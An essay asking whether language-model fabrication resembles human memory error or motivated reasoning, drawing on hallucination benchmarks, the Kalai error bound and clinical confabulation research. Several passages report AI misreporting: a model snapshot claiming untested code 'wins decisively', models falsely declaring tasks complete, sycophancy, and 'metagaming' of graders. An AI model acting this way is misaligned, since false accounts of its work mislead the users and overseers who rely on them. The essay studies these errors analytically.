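# Is model confabulation more like human motivated reasoning or like human memory error?

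## What language models make up, and what a comparison with people should explain

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce false statements and present them as true. They invent dates and book titles, misdescribe how they arrived at an answer, and report work they never did. Researchers describe this behaviour with terms borrowed from human psychology, which imply theories about why it happens. One theory compares a model to a person whose memory reconstructs the past incorrectly, and another to a person who reasons toward a conclusion they want. A third view is that both similarities are largely superficial.

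In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report a small test that shows the behaviour clearly. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond with a day and month if it knew. Three attempts in May 2025 produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. The researchers also asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different title, year and university. No model had the title or the year right.

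### How a model comes to answer

In pretraining, one stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. That text provides examples of fluent language but doesn't label statements as true or false, according to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the Kalai paper. Spelling errors fade as models grow because spelling follows patterns. But a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, and a model with no usable trace of it can still produce a date in the right form.

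Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers use example answers, human preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure grades outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many recent models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the final answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, the company's models learn through reinforcement learning to reason this way, try different strategies and recognise mistakes. The chain of thought is still an output, and it may not match the computation that determined the answer.

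### Three kinds of fabrication

Fabrication means false content that a model produces and presents as true, regardless of intent. The wrong birthdays are false claims about the world, the kind of fabrication that most tests measure.

A model can also give a false account of its own reasoning. Suppose a manager asks a model to choose between two job applicants and then asks for the reason. The model cites the winner's longer experience. If swapping the order of the two files reverses the choice, then the order influenced the choice and the explanation left it out. Fact-checking won't catch this, because the winner may really have had more experience. Catching it takes an experiment on the model or a look at its internal workings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, includes a score for "unfaithful thinking", which flags reasoning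 text that would surprise someone who had read only the reply. The score compares the reasoning text with the reply, and both could misdescribe the computation.

Models also make false reports about what they have done or what inputs they have seen. Anthropic scores two forms of this: misrepresenting the contents of files, tool results or earlier messages, and declaring a task finished or verified when it is not. In a coding session where it could not run code, an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and produced two candidate strategies. It wrote in its testing notes that version 2 "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had run neither version. In Anthropic's simulated audits, the final model misreported inputs and falsely claimed completion less often than earlier ones.

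Any comparison with people should account for these differences. DeepSeek-V3 may never have had Kalai's birthday in usable form. But the record of the coding session was in the text the model was working from, and it contained no test run. Poor storage of an old fact can't by itself explain why the model made one up.

Some cases fit more than one category. Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining “Hallucination” in LLMs*, asked LLaMA-2 7B, a small older model, to describe detritivores (animals that feed on dead matter) and then to cite a source for the description. It cited a paper that does not exist and included a summary. This response contains a false fact, that the paper exists, and a false account of where the answer came from.

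### Hallucination or confabulation

Engineers and journalists mostly call all this "hallucination". In people, a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, such as a voice that nobody else hears. Kalai and colleagues note that the error in models differs fundamentally from that experience. Smith and colleagues objected to the term in 2023, as Berberette and colleagues report, because it implies that a language model perceives something. They preferred "confabulation", the clinical word for false memories that patients produce without trying to deceive anyone. Berberette and colleagues agree that this word is closer, and add more specific labels for particular errors, taken from the psychology of memory and judgment.

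The newer word, "confabulation," also carries assumptions. In people, it covers false explanations as well as false memories, and by definition it involves no intent to deceive. Applying it to a model therefore assumes, before anyone has looked, that nothing like such an intent is involved. It also steers the discussion toward memory, because the clinical cases involve memory. Both assumptions may turn out to be right for some fabrications, but using the word is not evidence for either.

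### How often models fabricate

The measured rate at which models make things up depends heavily on the test and on how the rate is calculated. The most useful public figures for late 2026 come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without searching the web. The company's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals to answer. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

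That measure can mislead readers who take it for a share of all questions. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the test, 68%, and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 46, so it must get about 22% of all questions wrong, or about 69% of those it doesn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and its 11% rate on the same measure imply that it gets about 59% of all questions right and about 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 therefore gets more answers right but also fabricates more than four times as often. The questions are difficult, so these percentages are not estimates of everyday error rates.

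Models have still improved quickly. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models scored just above zero, with barely more right answers than wrong ones. The October 2026 revision dropped questions that had become too easy, so comparing net scores across the two versions understates the improvement.

Companies' own figures are harder to use. OpenAI reports a rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an internal test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, found that the company changed these to 2% and 9.4% on launch day and later restored the original numbers. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation barely describes the test and omits even the number of questions. There is no basis for comparing Astra's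 4.2% with Gemini 4 Argon's 4%.

How much a model fabricates also depends on abstention, meaning how readily it declines to answer. OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on a factual test called SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, was right on 24% of questions, wrong on 75%, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26%, and declined 52%. The two got almost the same number right, but the older model gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, by contrast, abstained less than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

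A count of wrong answers also combines different kinds of error. A model may repeat a common error from its training text with no sign of doubt, but at least some wrong answers are guesses. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

### Memory error and motivated reasoning

A memory error is a false recollection that arises from how a mind stores, rebuilds or attributes information. People keep fragments of an event and fill the gaps with what usually happens. Someone describing a childhood party may add a cake that was never there, because parties usually have cakes. People can also remember information but forget where it came from, which psychologists call source amnesia. For example, someone may repeat a friend's remark and sincerely believe they read it in a newspaper.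 These errors come from the same processes that usually produce usable memories, and they can happen without the person wanting the false version to be true.

In motivated reasoning, something other than the truth steers the reasoning toward a conclusion, usually through selective use of evidence. A football supporter watching a replay of a foul by the home side finds reasons to doubt it, but would have accepted the same foul by the visitors after one look. The supporter isn't lying, and may be quite convinced, but has scrutinized the evidence unevenly. Anthropic already applies the term to models, in two slightly different senses. Its working definition covers conclusions that are convenient for the task at hand and that shift with the task, which an experimenter can test. Its formal scoring criterion refers to a conclusion the model "has a stake in", which is harder to apply because someone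 must first show that a model has stakes.

Motivated reasoning and memory error can produce the same sentence. If a user insists on a wrong date and the model adopts it, Berberette and colleagues would class the error as suggestibility, the tendency of outside suggestions to become part of a memory. Another observer would call it sycophancy, a tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy, and see a motive. We can't tell which explanation is right from the transcript alone. It could help to put the same wrong date in a stray document instead of the user's message. If the model adopts it just as readily, the motive to please seems less important.

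### What a useful comparison should predict

A comparison with people is useful if it predicts things about models that a plain description of the errors does not. It should predict when fabrication occurs, which way the errors are biased, how they change with the stakes, and what reduces them. Researchers can check these predictions against a model's outputs, training and internal activity without assuming that it remembers, wants or feels anything as a person does.

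If model confabulation resembles human memory error, it should be more likely when information is thin or easily confused. Models should get obscure people's birthdays wrong more often than famous people's, and they should mix up people with similar names. Motivated reasoning can occur even when the information is excellent, as long as some answer is more convenient than the true one.

The direction of the errors is more informative. Memory errors tend toward what is typical, familiar or recently suggested, whoever benefits, while motivated errors tend toward the convenient answer. The birthday example fits neither pattern well. The three dates are scattered across the calendar, so nothing seems to have favoured any particular one. But the model gave a date each time, so if there is a bias here, it is toward answering.

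A person can have a stake in being right, as a witness under oath does, or in one particular answer, as a supporter of one side does. A larger penalty for error may make a forgetful witness more cautious, but it won't bring back a lost detail. A larger stake in one answer should make motivated reasoning worse but leave a plain memory error roughly unchanged. The equivalent experiments on a model change the penalty for a wrong answer or make one conclusion more convenient for the task.

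A document to consult, a search tool, or a check on where a claim came from should correct a memory error. More evidence helps less with motivated reasoning, because the reasoner can be selective with the new evidence too. The remedy for motivated reasoning is to remove whatever makes the wrong conclusion attractive, or to give the judgment to someone with no stake in it.

### A habit and a goal

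Training by reward suggests a comparison with motivated reasoning, but also makes that comparison easy to get wrong. Suppose two pupils answer every question in a multiple-choice exam that has no penalty for wrong answers. One has read the marking rules and wants the marks. A teacher has drilled the other never to leave a question blank, and that pupil isn't thinking about marks. Nobody could tell them apart from their papers. If they then sit an exam that announces a penalty for wrong answers, the pupil who wants marks starts leaving questions blank, while the drilled pupil still answers them all.

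Reinforcement learning can train a habit into a model in much the same way. Suppose the scoring gives a point for the correct birthday and nothing for a wrong date or "I don't know". A blind guess has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, as OpenAI notes of tests scored this way, while declining has no chance. Over many rounds, training makes the model more likely to guess. When a user later asks the question and nobody is scoring, the model may still guess, even if nothing inside it represents or seeks a score. The reward explains how the model acquired the habit, but this doesn't imply that the model is pursuing reward when it answers.

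Some models do reason about the marking rules as they work, which is much closer to what a pupil who wants marks does. OpenAI tracks what it calls "metagaming", in which a model reasons in its chain of thought about how graders or monitors will judge its answer. Among these cases, OpenAI separately flags those where the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result means.

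In ordinary examples of human motivated reasoning, people have a preference while they are reasoning. A sports fan watching a replay, for instance, wants the decision to go one way. Evidence that fabrication follows the rewards of training is therefore not yet evidence of motivated reasoning, since a habit learned in training would follow them too. Stronger evidence would come from changing the rewards and penalties stated in the prompt, with no further training, and seeing whether the answers change. But a model trained on prompts that announce penalties may have learned a more elaborate habit, guessing under one kind of instruction and declining under another. The test would therefore need a kind of penalty that was absent from the model's training.

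## Why some patients confabulate

Some patients with certain kinds of brain damage tell false stories about their own lives with no intent to deceive. Researchers have argued for more than a century over whether faulty memory alone explains this or whether the patients' wishes also play a part. This dispute is simpler than the one about models in one respect, since nobody doubts that patients have wishes. Even so, it has been hard to show that a wish produced a particular false memory.

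### Two patients

Korsakoff's syndrome is a severe, lasting memory loss caused by a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), usually after years of heavy drinking. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes a 61-year-old man, C, who entered a London hospital in the early 2000s. C thought the year was 1976, that he was 42 and that Richard Nixon was president. He said his brother had emigrated, although the brother was visiting every week. After about ten weeks on the ward, he said he had been there for two days. Some of his false statements had once been true. He claimed to have worked as an aircraft technician the year before, a job he had held 30 years earlier. His IQ was 90, not far below the 101 that testing suggested he had before the illness, so a general loss of intelligence doesn't explain his false statements.

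A burst aneurysm (a weak, bulging spot in an artery) can have a similar effect. Many confabulating patients had one on the anterior communicating artery, a short vessel beneath the front of the brain. *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations* (Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod, 1996) describes a 58-year-old woman with this injury who did not believe she was in a hospital. She walked into another patient's room and said it was her living room. She left a test session to watch her children, who she said were playing on the terrace. One morning she packed a suitcase and told a nurse she had to go and feed her little boy. Her children were all adults, and she got upset when people told her so.

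Other people may think such patients are lying. Psychiatric Times' *Confabulation* describes a 73-year-old man with the same kind of injury whose nursing-home aides called him "a liar and a troublemaker". But the woman with the suitcase acted on her stories, which suggests that she believed them. The psychologist Morris Moscovitch used the phrase "honest lying" in a 1995 chapter, *Confabulation*.

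### Spontaneous and provoked confabulation

In 1987 Kopelman introduced the terms that most researchers now use. Spontaneous confabulation occurs unprompted in the patient's everyday life, while provoked confabulation is a false answer prompted by a question or memory test. According to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, the psychiatrist Karl Bonhoeffer had distinguished similar types in 1901, but he used the name "confabulation of embarrassment" for false memories that seem to cover a gap. Unlike Bonhoeffer's name, Kopelman's term "provoked" describes only the circumstances and doesn't assume a motive.

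Kopelman's experiment dealt with provoked confabulation. He asked patients with Korsakoff's syndrome or Alzheimer's disease to recall short stories, and compared their mistakes with those of healthy people, including after a much longer delay. Psychiatric Times reports that the patients' errors resembled the ones healthy people make after long delays. Comparing the groups only at equal delays would mainly have shown that patients forget more. Because the longer delay weakened the healthy people's memories too, Kopelman could argue that provoked confabulation is a normal response to a faulty memory. He suggested that spontaneous confabulation requires frontal lobe damage as well as memory loss.

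Spontaneous and provoked confabulation can occur separately, which suggests that the first is not just a worse case of the second. Schnider and colleagues compared the two in 16 patients with severe amnesia. They counted patients as spontaneous confabulators only if they had ever acted on a confabulation, and six had. They measured provoked confabulation by the number of false words each patient added when recalling a word list. The woman with the suitcase added none. A 42-year-old woman who had been hit by a car added 37 but never confabulated in conversation. The six spontaneous confabulators averaged more false words than the other ten patients, about 20 against 12, but the difference was not statistically significant, and one patient who added 65 accounts for most of it.

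Patients who added more false words also remembered more of the real ones after a delay, with a rank correlation of 0.76. Schnider and colleagues suggest that these patients searched their damaged memories more widely and so found more memories, both true and false. Mythos 5.1 showed a similar trade-off when it abstained less than its predecessor. In both cases, a greater readiness to answer is enough to explain the extra errors, without assuming a preference for particular false answers.

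### Failures of memory and control

One explanation of spontaneous confabulation is that patients keep their memories but lose track of when things happened. To test this, Schnider and colleagues showed people a series of 120 pictures, some of which appeared several times, and asked them to identify the repeats. An hour later, they ran the test again with the same pictures but repeated different ones. They told participants to forget the first run and report only repeats within the current one. Someone who recognises a picture but can't tell which run they saw it in will report it as a repeat the first time it appears in the second run.

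The researchers calculated a score for this confusion:

(false alarms in run 2 ÷ correct detections in run 2) − (false alarms in run 1 ÷ correct detections in run 1)

Suppose a patient correctly detects 30 repeats in each run but makes 3 false alarms in the first and 15 in the second. The score is 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.4. Subtracting the first run corrects for some people's habit of saying "yes" too readily in any test, which would raise the false alarms in both runs. All the spontaneous confabulators who took the test scored higher than every other amnesic patient. They were no worse than the others at recognising pictures within the first run, and some performed normally, so lost information did not distinguish them from the other patients.

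Researchers later attributed confabulation to a failure of suppression rather than to missing time labels. In 1999, Schnider and Ptak compared six spontaneous confabulators with twelve other amnesic patients and ten healthy people. According to Relias Media's *A Mechanism of Confabulation Revealed*, their results suggest that confabulators may activate too many memories rather than too few. In *Spontaneous confabulation and the adaptation of thought to ongoing reality* (2003), Schnider argues that a healthy brain suppresses memories irrelevant to the present before the person consciously recognises them. He locates this filter in the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the brain just above the eye sockets. *Get real* describes a retired psychiatrist who repeatedly tried to leave hospital because she was convinced she had to meet her patients. On Schnider's account, her memory of working was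 genuine, but the filter failed to mark it as belonging to the past.

Confusing the past with the present explains true memories recalled in the wrong context well, but it explains stories that were never true less well. Patient C said that Marilyn Monroe's father had been a chauffeur, and that confusion doesn't obviously produce such an error. An earlier patient of Kopelman's, AB, also confabulated often about general knowledge, as well as about her own life.

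Asaf Gilboa and Moscovitch offer a broader account, in which remembering involves a search and then a check. A person asked about last Christmas has to work out what to look for, find a candidate memory, and judge whether it fits everything else they know. That judgment combines a rapid feeling that the memory is right with slower, more deliberate evaluation. Confabulation occurs when a poor search brings up the wrong material and the check fails to reject it. Since people also search memory for facts, this account can cover false general knowledge too.

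A well-known patient, whom *Stranger than Fiction* calls Henry, shows what happens when the deliberate check is weak. Henry said he had been married for four months and had four children. When the interviewer asked how that was possible, he said they were adopted. *The epistemic innocence of clinical memory distortions* uses the term "secondary confabulation" for such attempts to reconcile a false report with information that conflicts with it. Henry could see that something needed explaining, but he didn't reconsider whether he had been married for only four months.

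Schnider's account differs from Gilboa and Moscovitch's on which check has failed, but under both, a patient can confabulate without wanting the false story to be true.

### Are the false memories too pleasant?

Clinicians had long noticed that many confabulations flatter the patient. One of the 13 patients with severe confabulation in Aikaterini Fotopoulou's doctoral thesis, *Confabulation* (2005), described a visit from the president of the United States. He said they had discussed golf and he had felt that he could hold his own. Fotopoulou set out to test whether such stories are typical and whether they reflect what patients would like to be true.

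Fotopoulou, Conway and colleagues (2008), in *Is the content of confabulation positive?*, collected false memories from 10 confabulating patients with amnesia, 10 healthy people and 4 amnesic patients who did not confabulate. Raters unfamiliar with the study judged how pleasant the memories were. The confabulating patients distorted their past in more pleasant and self-enhancing ways than the other groups did, and the more depressed a patient was, the more positive the confabulations were. We'd expect the opposite if people simply remembered more good things when they were in a good mood, and the result fits the idea that the stories make patients feel better. *Confabulation* (2017) builds on that idea and proposes that the emotions people want to feel or avoid influence how they reconstruct the past. But a correlation across ten patients may not hold up in a larger sample, and four amnesic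 controls are too few to separate the effect of confabulating from that of amnesia.

Another, simpler explanation for pleasant confabulations is that most of these patients had better lives before their injuries. If a damaged filter lets old memories through at random, those memories will often be nicer than life on a hospital ward. A man who believes he is still working will seem to be boasting, even if he has no wish to flatter himself.

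In *Confabulation*, Fotopoulou, Conway and Solms (2007) report a recognition experiment that deals with part of this objection. They gave confabulating and non-confabulating amnesic patients descriptions of pleasant and unpleasant events from the past, the present and the planned future. Confabulating patients more often mistook past events or thoughts for currently relevant ones, as Schnider would predict. But they made this mistake more with pleasant events than with unpleasant ones. Since the test included both kinds, a shortage of unpleasant memories can't easily explain the difference.

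Another experiment in the thesis provides better evidence because it supplied the material to be remembered, so patients' previous lives could not simply provide the pleasant version. Fotopoulou asked participants to recall emotional stories, some about themselves and some about other people. The confabulating patients distorted the stories in self-serving ways that neither their amnesia nor their problems with planning and control could explain. The two papers closely follow other experiments in the thesis, so the three sources are not independent confirmations. *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* cites more independent support from Alkathiri and colleagues, who also found a positive bias in confabulating patients' false recall and recognition.

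### Objections and a combined view

Some confabulations are unpleasant. One patient in the thesis dreamt that rats had come into her house, and the following week insisted that rats had been in her room the day before. This looks like a mistake about where a memory came from. Dalla Barba and La Corte also point to unpleasant cases in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*. Fotopoulou can reply that the bias is only a tendency. The thesis also includes a patient with paranoid confabulations, and argues from two individual cases that patients' stories follow the values and goals they held before their injury. Including values and goals makes the theory more flexible but harder to refute. If both flattering and frightening stories count as motivated, researchers need to predict which kind a given patient will produce.

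Another motivational theory is that patients invent things to avoid admitting they don't remember. Schnider and colleagues tested this with 15 questions about people, places and words that don't exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" The spontaneous confabulators answered 3.2 of them on average, compared with 0.8 for healthy people and 1.1 for the other amnesic patients. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that patients had no indiscriminate urge to fill gaps. But only five spontaneous confabulators took the test, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Two of the five answered more fake questions than any healthy participant did.

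Whether patients confabulate may also depend on what the question is about. Dalla Barba and La Corte argue against gap-filling because patients don't confabulate when "I don't know" is the normal answer. Yet C and AB both confabulated unusually often on such questions when they concerned events in their own lives. Not knowing what you did last year is odder than not knowing who Princess Lolita is, which may explain the difference.

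Schnider's group also tested the emotional theory more directly, and reported in *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (2016) that positive emotion did not affect the filter. This counts against the idea that a pleasant memory gets past the filter because it is pleasant, but it counts less against the view that wishes affect which memories come up in the first place.

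The two sides have moved toward a combined view, in which brain damage stops patients from checking their memories against reality and wishes influence what they confabulate. Schnider's 2013 review, *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, maintains that a desire to fill gaps can't explain why patients act on their confabulations, but allows that it may help explain the content. Fotopoulou and colleagues likewise concluded that motivation contributes alongside defective monitoring. The combined view fits the woman with the suitcase. Damage explains why she couldn't tell that her memory of a hungry little boy was decades old, but not why she remembered him rather than a dental appointment. She may have wanted to be needed again, but she had also fed her children thousands of times, and a memory that well practised may come to mind without the help of a wish.

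### Explanations without access to the cause

Confabulation can occur without memory loss. Michael Gazzaniga and colleagues found a form of it in patients whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. In most people, the left half controls speech. After the operation, a picture shown only to the right half can guide the left hand, but the half that controls speech receives no information about the picture.

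In the best-known experiment, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient's left hemisphere a chicken's claw and his right hemisphere a snowy scene, and asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken, and his left hand chose a shovel, which went with the snow. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had seen him choose the shovel but hadn't seen the snow. An accurate answer would have been that he didn't know why his left hand had picked the shovel.

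Gazzaniga attributes such answers to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere that explains behaviour using whatever information it has. The patient's answer resembles that of the model in the earlier hiring example, which cites an applicant's experience when the order of the files determined its choice. A better memory wouldn't have helped the patient, because the relevant information never reached the part of his brain that controlled speech. His answer about the chicken shed didn't flatter him either, so any bias in it was toward having an explanation.

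The philosopher William Hirstein, in the 2005 book *Brain Fiction*, connects these patients with those who have memory disorders. On Hirstein's account, one process generates a false claim and a second fails to stop it. Confabulators all answer when they should admit ignorance. Hirstein thinks healthy people do this too, particularly when pressed on a subject they feel they should know about, and they can be just as confident when explaining a choice whose causes they don't know.

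Admitting ignorance is unpleasant, so some patients may confabulate to avoid it. *The epistemic innocence of clinical memory distortions* argues that an inaccurate report can give people with memory disorders an illusory sense of competence and spare them from being lost for words. But these benefits don't necessarily cause the confabulation. The patient with the shovel may have answered to avoid the discomfort of not knowing, or may simply have had a brain that produces explanations whenever someone asks for one. To tell the difference, an experimenter would have to make "I don't know" more or less embarrassing and see whether the answers changed.

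### Measuring the check and the content

Much of the dispute over patients comes from conflating why a patient fails to reject a false memory with why that memory has the content it does. A patient can have a fault in checking memories, a bias toward pleasant content, or both, and evidence for one doesn't count against the other.

The recognition experiment shows how to separate a failed check from a bias toward pleasant events. A researcher could give patients ten pleasant and ten unpleasant events from long ago and ask which are relevant now. A patient who accepts eight of each has a badly failed check but no bias. One who accepts eight pleasant events and two unpleasant ones has both problems. One who accepts two pleasant events and no unpleasant ones has a mostly working check, and the small difference may be chance. The total number of errors measures how badly the check has failed,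 and the gap between pleasant and unpleasant errors measures the bias.

For language models, the equivalent measures are how often a model presents something as true without a sound basis, and which kind of false statement it tends to make when several were possible. A high fabrication rate is evidence of a weak check, but it can't show that the model favours convenient answers.

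## The case for memory error

Healthy people remember things that never happened, including things they have no reason to want to be true, because they fill gaps in their memory. The basic argument for treating fabrication as memory error is that a model also keeps only an incomplete record of the text it learns from, yet has to produce specific answers.

### Memory as reconstruction

In *Remembering* (1932), the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett described asking people to read "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folktale, and retell it several times over long periods. His English readers left out parts that made little sense to them and replaced unfamiliar details with familiar ones, changing canoes to boats, for example. Bartlett concluded that people usually remember an outline and a few striking details, and fill in the rest from what they know about how such stories go, rather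 than recalling a stored copy.

Bartlett distinguished this reconstructive memory from reproductive memory, the rote repetition of material. Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, call the distinction an enduring contribution but point out that the evidence was thin. Bartlett published sample retellings with no totals, and later researchers had failed to reproduce the growing distortion. People's accounts improved when they retold the tale after short delays. But in 1999, Erik Bergman and Roediger reproduced Bartlett's pattern using delays of up to six months.

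### Words that were never on the list

Roediger and McDermott showed that simple word lists can produce strong false memories. Most researchers after Bartlett had assumed that only stories and real events would do this, and that people would recall a list by rote. Roediger and McDermott used a method that James Deese had published in 1959 and almost nobody had followed up. They took a word such as "sleep" and made a list of words that people associate with it, including bed, rest, awake, tired and dream, but left out "sleep" itself.

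In their first experiment, 36 students heard six lists of 12 words. After each list, they were told to write down the words they remembered without guessing. They wrote down the missing word for 40% of the lists, about as often as they recalled words from the middle of a list. They added any other wrong word on only 14% of the lists, so they weren't guessing freely. On a later recognition test, they said they had heard 84% of the missing words, 86% of the words that were on the lists, and 2% of unrelated words.

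In a second experiment with 30 students and lists of 15 words, false recall rose to 55%. This time the researchers also asked whether the students could relive hearing a word or were just sure it had been there. For lists they had already tried to recall, the students said they could relive hearing 72% of the missing words they accepted. Psychologists now call this procedure the Deese-Roediger-McDermott task, and Koriat, Pansky and Goldsmith (2011) describe its central result as widely replicated.

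The errors follow the associations between words, and nobody has a stake in whether "sleep" was on a list. Deese measured how often the words on each list made people think of the missing word, and found a correlation of 0.87 with how often other people falsely recalled it. The words on the "butterfly" list seldom made people think of "butterfly", and nobody falsely recalled it. A psychologist can therefore predict a particular false memory without knowing what the person wants.

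### Losing track of the source

Roediger and McDermott suggest that some students thought of "sleep" while listening and later mistook the thought for a word they had heard. This would be a failure of reality monitoring, Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye's 1981 term for the ability to tell what one perceived from what one only thought or imagined.

Johnson and colleagues later extended the idea to source monitoring, which covers every judgment about where a memory came from. On their account, people have to infer a memory's origin because memories aren't labeled with it. A memory with sounds, a place and a time probably came from perception, while one that includes the effort of working something out probably came from thought. These inferences are usually right, but a vividly imagined event can pass for a real one. For example, someone may leave home convinced they locked the door when they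 only thought about locking it.

### John Dean's testimony

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has compared models' fabrications to John Dean's Watergate testimony. In June 1973 Dean, formerly President Nixon's White House counsel, told a Senate committee about conversations with Nixon during the cover-up. He gave so much detail that some writers called him a human tape recorder. The public then learned that Nixon had secretly taped the meetings.

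In *John Dean's Memory* (1981), the psychologist Ulric Neisser compared Dean's testimony with transcripts of two meetings. Dean got both the words and the gist wrong when he described the opening of the first meeting, in September 1972. He said Nixon began by praising his work, but Nixon did not. Dean was more accurate about the second, in March 1973, especially the part where he delivered a report he had prepared. He was also right about the most important fact, that a cover-up existed and Nixon was part of it. Neisser concluded that a memory of a single meeting can express what was true of a series of meetings.

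Hinton thinks Dean was trying to tell the truth, and that the same process produced both his true memories and his false details. In both brains and neural networks, experience changes the strengths of connections, and remembering uses those connections to produce something plausible rather than looking up a stored file. On this view, a model that invents a title for Kalai's real dissertation is doing much the same thing as Dean.

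However, Dean is an awkward example for this argument, because Neisser thought Dean's ambition had shaped his errors. Dean remembered the president treating him as he would have liked, and he exaggerated his own role. Fotopoulou reported similarly flattering distortions in confabulating patients. The word lists are a cleaner model of memory error, since the false memories they produce don't flatter the person remembering.

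### Why imitating text produces errors

Hinton's comparison concerns how models store information. A mathematical result from Kalai and colleagues addresses why a model trained to imitate text would produce false details even if that text contained no errors. They presented it in a 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in April 2026.

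The argument starts with all plausible texts of a given kind, such as every statement that gives a person a birthday. Each text is either valid or an error. Pretraining gives the model a probability for each text, and the model generates texts with those probabilities.

The same probabilities can also sort texts. Imagine a test that is half valid texts from the training data and half errors picked at random. The sorting rule labels a text valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and labels it an error otherwise. A model that almost never generates errors must give errors very low probabilities, so this rule should sort well. It follows that if the rule sorts badly, the model generates errors. The exact relationship is:

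err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- **err** is the probability that the model generates an error.
- **err_iiv** is the share of the test that the rule sorts wrongly. The letters stand for "is it valid".
- **|V|** and **|E|** are the numbers of valid texts and errors. The threshold is 1/|E|.
- **δ** (delta) measures one kind of mismatch with the training data. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and the share of the training data that those texts make up.

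One of the two ways the rule can go wrong is by accepting an error to which the model gives a probability above the threshold. Each such error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. The factor of 2 in the formula comes from this comparison.

The rule can also reject valid texts that fall below the threshold. Suppose those texts make up 30% of the training data, and therefore 15% of the test. If the model matches its training data, about 30% of what it generates must also fall below the threshold. Valid texts can make up only a little of that 30%, at most |V|/|E|, because there are few of them and each has a tiny probability, so the rest must be errors.

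A single birthday shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose the only valid statement is the person's true birthday, and the model has no information about it and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 errors, so the threshold is 1/364, and every date falls just below it. The rule therefore rejects every date, which is correct for the errors but wrong for the true date, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is then 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also about 99.7%. For spelling, a good model can distinguish valid from invalid statements almost perfectly, so err_iiv is close to zero and the bound does not imply that the model will make errors.

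A model can escape the bound if it stops resembling its training data. One that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large. A well-trained model should have a small δ after pretraining, because if the total probability above the threshold were too high or too low, scaling it down or up would improve the model's score on the training objective. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, before reinforcement learning.

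### Facts that appear only once

The bound depends on how often a model cannot tell true from false. For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues estimate this from the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher in an unfamiliar forest records 100 sightings, and 20 are of species that appear only once in the notes. Many one-off sightings suggest that many species remain unseen, and Turing's estimate of the chance that the next bird will be a species not yet in the notes is 20 in 100.

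Birthdays work the same way. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, then roughly 20% of birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays never appeared in it. A pretrained model should therefore err on at least about 20% of them. The full version of the rule, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. N is the number of training examples, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of zero, the two middle terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so the model must err on at least about 18% of questions.

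The phrase "20% of birthday facts" is slightly loose, because the singleton rate is a share of all statements, including repeats. Suppose ten statements cover four people, two who appear once each and two who appear four times each. Half the people appear only once, but the singleton rate is 2 in 10. The error rate is likewise calculated as if users asked about each person as often as that person appears in the training data. A user who asked only about obscure people would see more errors.

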